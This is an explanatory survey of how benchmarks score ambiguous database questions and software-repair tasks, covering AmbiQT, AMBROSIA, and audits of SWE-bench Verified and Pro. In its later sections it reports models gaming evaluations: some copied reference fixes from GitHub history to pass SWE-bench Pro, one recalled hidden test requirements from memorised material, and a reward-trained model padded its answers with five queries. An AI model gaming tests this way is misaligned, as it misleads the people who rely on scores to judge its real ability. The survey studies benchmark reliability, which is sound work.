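A benchmark can store a reference query for each interpretation of a question and give full credit only if the model returns all of them. Much of the later work on ambiguous database questions uses two such benchmarks, AmbiQT and AMBROSIA.

### Ambiguity in the database and in the wording

In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) built AmbiQT by making four kinds of change to Spider's databases without changing its questions. Each of the 3,046 questions has two correct queries.

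| Change to the database | Questions | Example | The two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar columns replace one | 1,240 | The names of high school students | Return `full_name` or `given_name` |
| Two similar tables replace one | 1,417 | "How many singers do we have?" | Count the rows of `performer` or of a table with a similar name |
| A second table also holds one of the columns | 288 | "What are the makers and models?" | Read one table, or join two |
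| A new table stores totals and averages | 101 | The average weight of each type of pet | Calculate the averages, or look them up |

In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) object that copying and renaming tables stores the same information twice, which a well-designed database would not do. If the copies hold the same data, the user also gets the same answer whichever copy the query uses.

Saparina and Lapata built AMBROSIA around ambiguity in the wording of questions. A language model generated 846 small databases, with three to five rows in most tables, and people with SQL experience wrote questions about them. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions with 2,965 interpretations in total. Saparina and Lapata checked that the interpretations of each question return different results on its database. The questions have three kinds of ambiguity.

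Scope ambiguity arises when it is unclear what a word such as "each" or "every" covers. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym, or only the activities that all the gyms offer.

Attachment ambiguity arises when a phrase could belong to more than one part of a sentence. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) discusses AMBROSIA's request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." The result has two rows if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs, because the result then includes day spas at any price.

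The third kind is vagueness, where a general expression could refer to several things in the database. In a banking database, "who" in "Who issued CD Special?" could mean the bank, the branch or both.

By design, AMBROSIA excludes uncertainty about which columns to return, although Xu and colleagues found that this was one of the most frequent causes of failure on BIRD and Spider.

### Recall and precision over interpretations

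Suppose a question has n interpretations, each with a reference query in the set R, and the model returns a list of queries P. Recall is the share of interpretations whose result appears among the results of the model's queries:

recall = (1/n) · Σ over r ∈ R of [max over p ∈ P of s(p, r)]

Here s(p, r) is 1 if the two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. Best-match scoring would take the maximum over R as well, instead of the average. Averaging over references was a problem for shell commands because no single command could resemble them all. Here a different query can match each reference, so a perfect score is still possible after a valid reference is added.

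Saparina and Lapata also report AllFound, the share of ambiguous questions with a recall of 1, and precision, the share of returned queries that match a reference. A clear question has only one reference, so each additional query with a different result lowers precision.

The table shows how the measures treat several answers to the question about CD Special, which has three interpretations.

| Queries the model returns | Best match | Recall | Precision |
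|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| The bank; the branch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The bank; the branch; both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same three and two wrong queries | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |

Best-match scoring gives all four answers full marks. Recall gives different scores to the first three but doesn't penalise the two wrong queries in the last row, so a benchmark that reported only recall would reward long lists of queries.

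Recall can also be too strict. If the third query shows the bank and the branch side by side, its output includes what a user who wanted either one was looking for, but a system that returns only this query gets a recall of 1/3. A scorer that allowed extra columns would raise this to 1.

Mistakes in the list of interpretations also affect these measures. If the list omits a valid interpretation, a model can still get full recall by returning the others, but returning a query for the missing one lowers its precision. If the list includes an unreasonable interpretation, this lowers the recall of a model that sensibly leaves it out.

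### How often early models found every interpretation

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether each set of five outputs contained at least one of the two correct queries, and whether it contained both. On questions with two similar columns, T5-3B, a model trained on Spider, returned at least one correct query for 59.0% of the questions and both for 11.7%. ChatGPT returned at least one for 52.7% and both for 22.7%.

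Most of the five outputs were small variations on a single query. For the question about high school students, T5-3B returned three queries that used `given_name` and differed mainly in how they grouped the rows, plus two with incorrect column names. None of the five used `full_name`. Tripling the number of outputs helped only a little, except where the ambiguity was between tables.

When asked to give every interpretation of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions, Llama 3 70B had the highest recall of the 2024 models, at 30.7%. Its recall on the clear versions was 64.5%. It found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. Llama also strongly favored certain interpretations. When it answered an attachment question correctly, it applied the ambiguous phrase to both parts of the sentence 98% of the time.

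However, Llama's recall was 24.0% even on the clear versions of the attachment questions, so many of the missing queries may have been too difficult for it.

### A reward for finding every interpretation

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model with a reward based on recall and precision. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model wrote up to five interpretations of a question, each with its own query.

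To calculate the reward, the scorer pairs the model's queries with the references. Each query and each reference can belong to at most one pair, and the scorer chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Let M be this total, A the set of references and P the set of queries. The reward is

- M/|A| if the question is ambiguous, which is recall
- M/|P| if the question is clear, which is precision.

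For SQL, the similarity is again 1 or 0, so M is the number of references found. One-to-one pairing matters more in the paper's other task, answering questions about a text, where the reward gives partial credit for shared words. Without the pairing, one vague answer could get partial credit from several references.

This reward can favour longer lists when a model is unsure. Suppose a model can write two plausible queries but can't tell whether the question is ambiguous. Returning both earns 1 if the question is ambiguous and 1/2 if it is clear. Returning only the more likely query earns 1/2 if the question is ambiguous and at most 1 if it is clear. Returning both is therefore at least as good whenever half or more of the questions are ambiguous. The researchers trained on three ambiguous examples for every clear one, so returning both would earn 0.875 on average, and returning one would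 earn at most 0.625.

They trained Qwen3 4B, a small model by current standards. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training, a much larger model, and a version fine-tuned to reproduce the benchmark's interpretations and queries. All figures are percentages on AMBROSIA.

| Model | Recall, ambiguous questions | All interpretations found | Recall, clear questions | Precision, clear questions |
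|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 22.5 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 46.2 | 18.3 | 74.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 58.8 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the reward | 82.4 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |

The model trained with the reward also found both interpretations for 49.1% of the AmbiQT questions, without training on that benchmark. The fine-tuned version found both for only 9.1%, probably because it had learned patterns specific to AMBROSIA.

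Yin and colleagues found that the reward-trained model returned five queries for every question, which produced about three different results on average. A precision of around 75% seems possible with so many outputs only if the scorer counts repeats of a correct query as correct.

They also found that the model depends on seeing the stored data. AMBROSIA's databases fit in the prompt, but a company's database may be too large or too private to include. When the prompt contained only the names and structure of the tables, the model's recall over all questions fell from 85.4% to 69.1%. In Yin and colleagues' own system, one agent proposes an interpretation and another looks for a competing one, and the system keeps both only if their queries return different results. Without the stored data, the system's recall with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell less, from 81.8% to 75.7%. With the full database, it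 returned only 1.76 queries per question.

### Separating inability from failure to report

If a model finds only one of two interpretations, its recall is 1/2, whether it couldn't write the second query or just didn't return it. Xu and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. They wrote 204 sets of three requests that differ only in how they handle one choice. In the rental-price set, two specific requests each spell out one of the two calculations, and the open request asks only for the "average rental price per day".

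All three requests come with the same prompt, which asks the model to state any important assumption and add queries for other interpretations the request supports. If the model answers both specific requests correctly but returns only one interpretation for the open request, the difficulty of the other query can't explain the omission.

The four current models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. The next table covers only the sets in which a model got both specific requests right.

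| Model | Open requests answered with both interpretations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

Xu and colleagues also started from the sets where a model missed an interpretation. In 72% to 94% of them, the same model could compute the missing interpretation when asked for it directly, so lack of SQL skill explains only a minority of the misses.

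The remaining misses can have different causes. A specific request supplies the missing interpretation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had thought of it when it answered the open request. The model may have overlooked the choice, or noticed it and decided that the alternative wasn't worth mentioning. The prompt also told models not to invent alternatives, which may have made them cautious. Even in sets where a model said that the choice was open and could compute both interpretations, it returned only one 10% to 65% of the time, depending on the model.

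Ties were the hardest case. No model returned both interpretations for more than one of the 22 sets about ties. Each model wrongly called the choice open in at most one of its 204 responses to specific requests.

Having the model first list the possible interpretations and then answer each one separately helped more than generating more answers. On 111 open requests, this raised the number answered with both interpretations from 64 to 78 for Sonnet and from 47 to 62 for GPT-6 Sol, without lowering precision on specific requests. On 55 of the sets, five separate answers to a prompt that asked only for SQL together covered both interpretations in at most 14 sets for any model, while a single Sonnet response to the usual prompt covered both in 34.

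Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 120 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. The models could compute only 49% to 66% of the interpretations they missed, so inability explained more of the misses than in the original analysis. Even when a model correctly answered every clear version of a question, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous version only 12% to 28% of the time.

### The cost of a complete list

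Measuring recall requires a complete list of interpretations, which takes a lot of work to compile. For *ARCS*, the researchers annotated 101 questions about six real databases themselves, because the task required expertise in both language and databases. Each question took about 2.5 hours, for a total of roughly 250 hours.

One of the questions asks for "the total revenue for each nation in 1995" and is ambiguous in four ways. Revenue could be before or after discounts, and could include or exclude returned items. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's. The year could be that of any of four dates, from the order date to the date the goods were received. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 interpretations, each with its own query.

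The researchers developed their guidelines while annotating. When they rechecked the questions with the finished guidelines, they found errors in over 60%, including missing open choices and interpretations. A final check found errors in fewer than 2%. The true rate could be higher, since the same team did all three rounds and could have overlooked the same interpretation each time. But a benchmark annotated in one round could easily penalise models for valid interpretations that its annotators missed.

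*ARCS* can check whether a model identifies each open choice and its options, instead of comparing complete queries. This reduces the revenue question from 32 items to ten. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting found every annotated choice and option in 61.1% of the tasks, but it always added something, so it never matched the annotated list exactly. GPT-6 Sol found everything in 40.8% of the tasks and matched the list exactly in 9.3%. Some of the additions were clearly wrong, such as treating a phrase with an obvious meaning as ambiguous.

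The list also depends on which choices a benchmark settles by convention. The instructions in *ARCS* tell models to return all tied rows, so the question about the tallest superhero would have only one interpretation there, compared with two in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### Letting the model ask

Another way to score ambiguous requests is to give the user one intended meaning and let the model ask about it, so the benchmark needs only one reference for each task. This is fairer than BIRD's single reference because the model can find out which interpretation the user intended.

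Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested this with agents that write and run code to train predictive models. They made an ambiguous copy of each of 112 clear tasks. One of the clear tasks was to predict the number of bicycle rentals, given in the `count` column. For the ambiguous copy, they renamed this column `val_1`, added an artificial column called `val_2`, and asked the agent to "predict value". Only predictions of `val_1` counted as correct.

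On the 51 tasks of this type, five agents predicted the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time when they could not ask for clarification. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these error rates are weak evidence about skill. A more informative result is that at most 4% of the agents' final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that would let the user correct the choice.

In another condition, the agent could ask one question of up to 50 words before starting, and a second model answered truthfully. GPT-5.4's average score was 0.61 on the clear tasks, 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, and 0.52 when it could ask a question.

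Because every task has a clear and an ambiguous version, Stoisser and colleagues could also measure whether agents ask questions at the right time. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94% of the ambiguous prediction targets and none of the clear ones. The other 61 tasks omitted the measure used to score predictions, and GPT-5.4, given the same kind of prompt, asked about it in none of them, so good judgement about one kind of omission may not extend to another.

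Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, allowed conversations of up to ten turns. Their simulated user has a fixed list of preferences and reveals one only if the model asks about it or gives an answer that violates it. The researchers count wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question costs

1 / I^(1 − k/m)

where I is the number of interpretations, m the number of preferences and k the number already settled. With four interpretations and two preferences, an irrelevant question costs 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once the model knows one preference, and 1 once it knows both. Early exploration is therefore cheap.

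For AMBROSIA, each interpretation got its own conversation, 2,689 in total. The table shows GPT-5.4's results with three prompts. The middle columns give averages per conversation. A clean conversation has none of the three problems.

| Prompt | Final accuracy | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice about ambiguity | 66.2% | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
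| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 61.7% | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Advice based on past mistakes | 68.7% | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |

Without advice, the model usually answered immediately and relied on the user to correct it. The 2,689 conversations come from 1,141 questions, so a model that always answers immediately with the same interpretation can be right the first time in at most 42% of conversations. The 36.0% in the first row is close to that limit, so the model has to ask questions to do much better. Telling it to ask whenever a request is ambiguous reduced wrong assumptions but produced so many poor questions that fewer conversations were clean. The best prompt came from reviewing 600 earlier conversations, including some on AMBROSIA, so it may work less well on other tasks.

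### When to list and when to ask

Returning every interpretation works well when there are only a few and each takes little computation, as with most database questions. In Xu and colleagues' simulation on AMBROSIA, where one question in five was ambiguous, listing the answers took 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first. The simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, but a real person might not when shown two similar numbers.

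Asking for clarification makes more sense when each attempt takes a long time. Some tasks in Stoisser and colleagues' study allow up to 24 hours of work, so training a separate model for every interpretation would be wasteful. Asking also works better when there are many open choices, since answering four questions is easier than comparing 32 tables.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *ARCS*, a system can show the user the options for each open choice and write the query after the user picks. With o4-mini, a 2025 model, this produced the intended result in 42.4% of tasks. Free conversation did nearly the same (43.7%) but required about twice the estimated effort from the user. Listing complete interpretations of the question succeeded in only 28.9% of tasks, mainly because it worked poorly for questions with several open choices.

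## Software repair graded by hidden tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which models repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep and discuss their code. The model receives a bug report or feature request, has no user to ask for clarification, and submits only one answer. Tests that the model never sees determine whether its change counts as correct.

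### How a code change becomes a task

On GitHub, someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A developer then proposes a code change in a pull request, often with tests for the new behaviour. The project's maintainers merge the change if they approve it.

SWE-bench repeats this with a model in the developer's place. The model receives the issue text as its instruction, along with the code as it was before the developer's change. It submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. The scorer applies the patch, adds the developer's tests and runs two groups of them, both of which the patch must pass. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the developer's change, so they check whether the patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the change, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

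Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests and discarded every task that had no fail-to-pass test or did not install, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, an issue has 195 words, its project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's patch edits 33 lines.

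The scorer never compares the model's patch with the developer's, and Jimenez and colleagues point out that models are free to find other solutions. But the developer wrote the tests to check one change. A test can call a function by the name the developer chose, or require the exact words of an error message, and a patch that solves the problem with a different name or wording will fail. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so one such detail can decide the result.

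OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. A developer could make the function obey the setting, remove the setting, or keep it and warn people that it does nothing. The hidden test accepts only a warning whose wording names two version numbers, which the developers settled on in a discussion that the model can't see. A patch that makes the setting work therefore fails through interpretation mismatch, while a differently worded warning fails because of an unstated requirement.

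### The human screening of 2024

To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. The reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. The rubric, OpenAI's *SWE-b annotation instructions*, told reviewers not to read the discussion below the issue and to imagine an experienced engineer who has the full code but cannot ask for clarification.

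The most severe of the three ratings counted for each question. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the difficult ones as possible, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

The 68.3% probably overestimates the share of faulty tasks, because one severe rating was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer independently gave a sound task a severe rating 10% of the time, three reviewers would remove 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained.

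GPT-4o's best result was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened one. The screened tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones. One would expect this if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

### The tasks that o3 did not solve consistently

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material faults. In 35.5% of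 the tasks, the tests were too strict and required an implementation detail that the issue does not mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue leaves out, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The example of an overly strict test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user asked for pyreverse to show type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developer put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs, even if it interprets the issue correctly and draws the diagrams the user asked for.

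The second example comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, as with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The pull request fixed this bug and two others from separate issues, and its tests cover all three. The benchmark gives the model only the issue about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

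OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks accept at least one solution that o3 found, but they may still reject other correct solutions or let wrong patches pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%.

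If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 (2025) solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. The model's reasoning stated that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1, so the model had evidently learned from public material what the hidden tests would require.

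### Correct patches rejected and poor patches accepted

METR, which evaluates AI models, found far fewer false rejections in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Among the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found valid patches for only one issue.

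With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies also measured different things. METR counted valid patches among those that failed, while OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject a valid patch if someone submitted one. If a model misunderstands the pylint code and its patch draws the wrong diagrams, rejecting that patch is correct even if the test is unfair. As models improve, more of their failed patches will be valid, so the same faulty tests will distort the scores more.

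METR's main finding was that maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers, who approved only 68% of the original human patches when they didn't know where the patches came from. Some of the refusals were about style, which the tests don't check. Others were for patches that broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue, and those patches are false acceptances.

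### Written requirements in SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was meant to avoid the problem of unstated details. ItCollects 1,865 larger tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them published. Each task is built from two consecutive versions of a project, and the reference patches change 107 lines on average. People then rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. For example, if a test checks for a certain error message, a requirement specifies that message. Where necessary, an interface section names the functions and classes that the tests call. Such a section would have fixed the pylint task.

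At first, the best model solved 23.3% of the public tasks. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the tests might still reject valid solutions and that the added detail might make the tasks too prescriptive.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. A post published the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. The most frequent fault was tests that checked too little. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supplied an email address. The task requirements also often described details of the reference patch that no test checked.

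Another task was to add an operator that is true if a value is not in a list. The developers accidentally implemented the opposite, and one of their tests expected "false" for the value 3 and a list that does not contain 3. They later corrected this, but the benchmark uses the earlier version, so a correct patch fails.

### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI then audited all 731 public tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review of those 286, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

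OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand an implementation detail that the instruction does not specify | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompts | The instruction omits a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested change | Incomplete patches pass |
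| Misleading prompts | The instruction contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Patches that follow the instruction fail |

One misleading prompt is for a program that formats tables of contents. Its instruction prescribes the exact spacing and shows one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two.

The second category is the hardest to judge, because the code in an existing project can make clear a lot that the instruction leaves out. Suppose an issue asks for a new check on user input but does not name the error to raise. If all the neighbouring checks raise a `ValueError`, a competent developer will do the same, but a reviewer who read only the issue would count the error type as an open choice.

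The investigator agents therefore worked inside a copy of the project, where they could read nearby files, run the tests and see where earlier attempts had failed. They looked for conventions in the code that would settle a missing detail, and treated the instruction as underspecified only if they found none. In the pylint task, for instance, a developer could learn from the code how the project usually names its functions, but not that this one has to be called `get_annotation`. The agents repeated each investigation several times independently before the researcher read their summaries.

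The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This overstates their agreement, because the engineers often chose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. The first two categories are also hard to separate. The pylint test is overly strict if one thinks the function's name should not matter, and otherwise the issue is underspecified.

Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so any broken tasks among the other 445 are missing from both totals. The engineers judged each task before reading the filter's analysis, but they presumably knew that every task had been flagged. "Not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of the 286 flagged tasks.

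### How models passed broken tasks

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed many broken ones, even if every failure was on a broken task. Low-coverage tests account for some of these passes. The table shows how many remain unexplained if the model passed every task whose main fault was low coverage.

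| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks the model passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Passes on tasks with other faults | at least 26 | at least 36 |

If the model also failed some sound tasks, the numbers in the second and fourth rows are higher.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. An overly strict test rejects many correct patches, but a model's patch may happen to use the same function name or output format as the developer's. This will happen more often the better the model predicts how programmers usually name things.

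The model may also have memorised the answer, as GPT-5.2 had with `edit_only`. OpenAI found less evidence of memorised solutions in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch word for word.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from a project's recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. It passed only 237 of these tasks when its access to GitHub was blocked. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, more than enough to account for the unexplained passes in the table, although this may not be the model that scored 80.3%.

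Copying also hides faults in the instruction, because a model that has the developer's patch doesn't need the details that the instruction leaves out. A high pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark's tasks are fair.

### Attributing failures in SWE-bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. Most of them were at Scale AI, which created the benchmark. They first ran an automatic audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised these. Two further audits checked for remaining faults.

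In the artifact audit, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch without running any code. After a person reviewed the results, 161 tasks remained suspect.

In the failure audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, each with two different sets of tools. A judge model then read each failed attempt, the patch and the tests, and attributed the failure to the model or to the task. It attributed the failure to the task if the patch was consistent with a reasonable reading of the instruction. This is the distinction between interpretation mismatch and model error, extended to unstated requirements and faults in the scoring software. The failure audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed.

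One of the 54 was a task for vuls, a security scanner. The program had to list the applications on a Mac and, if it could not read an application's name, use the name of its folder. Two of the model configurations reported `Sample.app`, which is the folder's name. The test requires `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. Both the artifact audit and the failure audit included the same evidence about the test, but only the failure audit also included a sensible patch that failed it, which makes this kind of fault much easier to notice.

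Engineers examined all 200 flagged tasks. They left 43 unchanged, repaired 68 and removed 89 from the benchmark. A final review then led to changes in 340 other tasks, mostly to the files that control grading. The table counts each repaired or removed task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Example | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | The test expects `Sample` instead of `Sample.app` | 119 | 22 |
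| Instruction contradicts the tests | The instruction and the test give a function different types of input | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | It names the block of code to edit | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | A cache that never stores anything passes | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the scoring software or its setup | An unrelated failure in the same test file sinks a correct patch | 228 | 19 |
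| Other | | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 tasks, 66% of the benchmark, is more than twice the number that OpenAI's agents judged broken. But over half of the 480 had faults in the scoring software, which OpenAI's categories don't cover. Unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests account for 190 tasks, or 26%, close to OpenAI's 27.4%.

Dan and colleagues required the instruction to state every behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, while OpenAI's agents excused an omission if the surrounding code made up for it. Of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements, 94 came from the final review rather than from a confirmed flag. Some of those additions may have spelled out what a careful reader would have inferred from the code.

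### What happened to the scores

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. The other ten systems scored between 87.2% and 99.1%. The rise from 80.3% does not measure the effect of the repairs, because the newer results come from newer models that had no access to GitHub and were not scored on the discarded tasks.

Results on individual tasks give better evidence. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration they had tried on the old versions failed the same 18 tasks. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. In the vuls task, five systems succeeded once the instruction specified that the program should remove `.app`. The models could already write these programs but had lacked a piece of information.

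Repairs to the scoring software changed some grades even though the patches stayed the same. In one task, correct patches by the models Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 edited a file that the hidden tests also had to change. The old scorer could not combine the two edits and recorded a failure. This fault had caused 44 of the two models' runs to fail, and no runs failed this way after the repair.

### Rewriting the instruction or loosening the tests

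When instructions and tests disagreed, Dan and colleagues changed instructions but never tests. If the tests were at fault, they discarded the task, because in their view weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. They also discarded tasks whose tests checked how the developer had written the code, since explaining that in the instruction would have given the solution away.

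To validate a repair, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new instruction, without having seen the old one or the reference patch. The repair went into the release only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than rereading the text, but it tries only one solution. If the tests still rejected 30% of the solutions that competent engineers would write, the repair would pass the check 70% of the time. If three engineers wrote solutions independently and all three had to pass, the repair would pass only 34% of the time (0.7³).

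Rewriting also has a drawback that this check can't detect. Every added detail removes a decision that a developer would normally make, so the benchmark increasingly measures how well a model follows a specification. Deng and colleagues were already worried about this in the first version. In 22 tasks, the instructions went so far as to give away part of the solution.

Loosening the tests would keep more of the original task. For vuls, the tests could accept both `Sample` and `Sample.app`, as MBUPP does with its several sets of assertions. For pylint, they could run pyreverse and inspect the diagram, so the helper function's name would not matter. But someone has to write the new tests, and looser tests can accept more wrong patches. METR's maintainers had already found wrong patches among those that passed the existing tests.

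The better remedy probably depends on whether users would see the detail. People who read the scanner's report will see whether an application is listed as `Sample` or `Sample.app`, so an instruction can reasonably specify it. Users of pyreverse never see the name `get_annotation`, so adding it to the issue would make the task fair only by requiring something nobody wanted.

### Publishing the audits

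After its second audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also apply to existing benchmarks. Each published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the maintainers did to prevent leaks. The score on any cleaner subset of the benchmark would appear too. Outsiders cannot currently check the internal benchmarks that companies cite when they release a model, and the rule would cover those as well.

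Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its 2026 audits but not its verdict on each task. In 2024 it had released all the reviewers' ratings, so anyone could apply a more lenient rule than taking the most severe of three ratings. With a list of the 200 or 249 broken tasks, other researchers could check the disputed verdicts and rescore their models without the tasks they agreed were broken. They could also count how many of the 587 passes were on tasks with weak tests. The published totals only give upper and lower limits for that number.

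## Finding test requirements that the instruction never states

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, but it had five engineers review each suspect task, which few benchmark authors can afford. In 2026 several groups of researchers therefore tried to automate the engineers' job of deciding whether the model made a mistake or the tests required something it could not have known.

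*Relic* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, states a useful principle for such decisions: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a program must read any valid JSON file, *Relic* explains, the hidden tests may use JSON files that the model has never seen. But if the instruction lists only the JSON and CSV formats, and the tests also include YAML files, the tests have added a requirement.

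### Tracing the names in the tests

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looks for unstated requirements in the test code. An automatic audit lists every name, file path and literal (a fixed value, such as the wording of a message) that a test depends on. It then classifies each one by whether an agent could find or infer it. The audit covers five programming languages and doesn't run any code. On examples held back for validation, its precision was 89.2% and its recall was 92.9%, so about one flag in nine was wrong and it missed about one real case in 14.

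Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, where agents develop seven projects through 98 milestones in total, each building on earlier ones. In 25 milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the description omits and that an agent could not infer. Across 35 published runs, build units (parts of a project that compile together) with such a dependency failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one.

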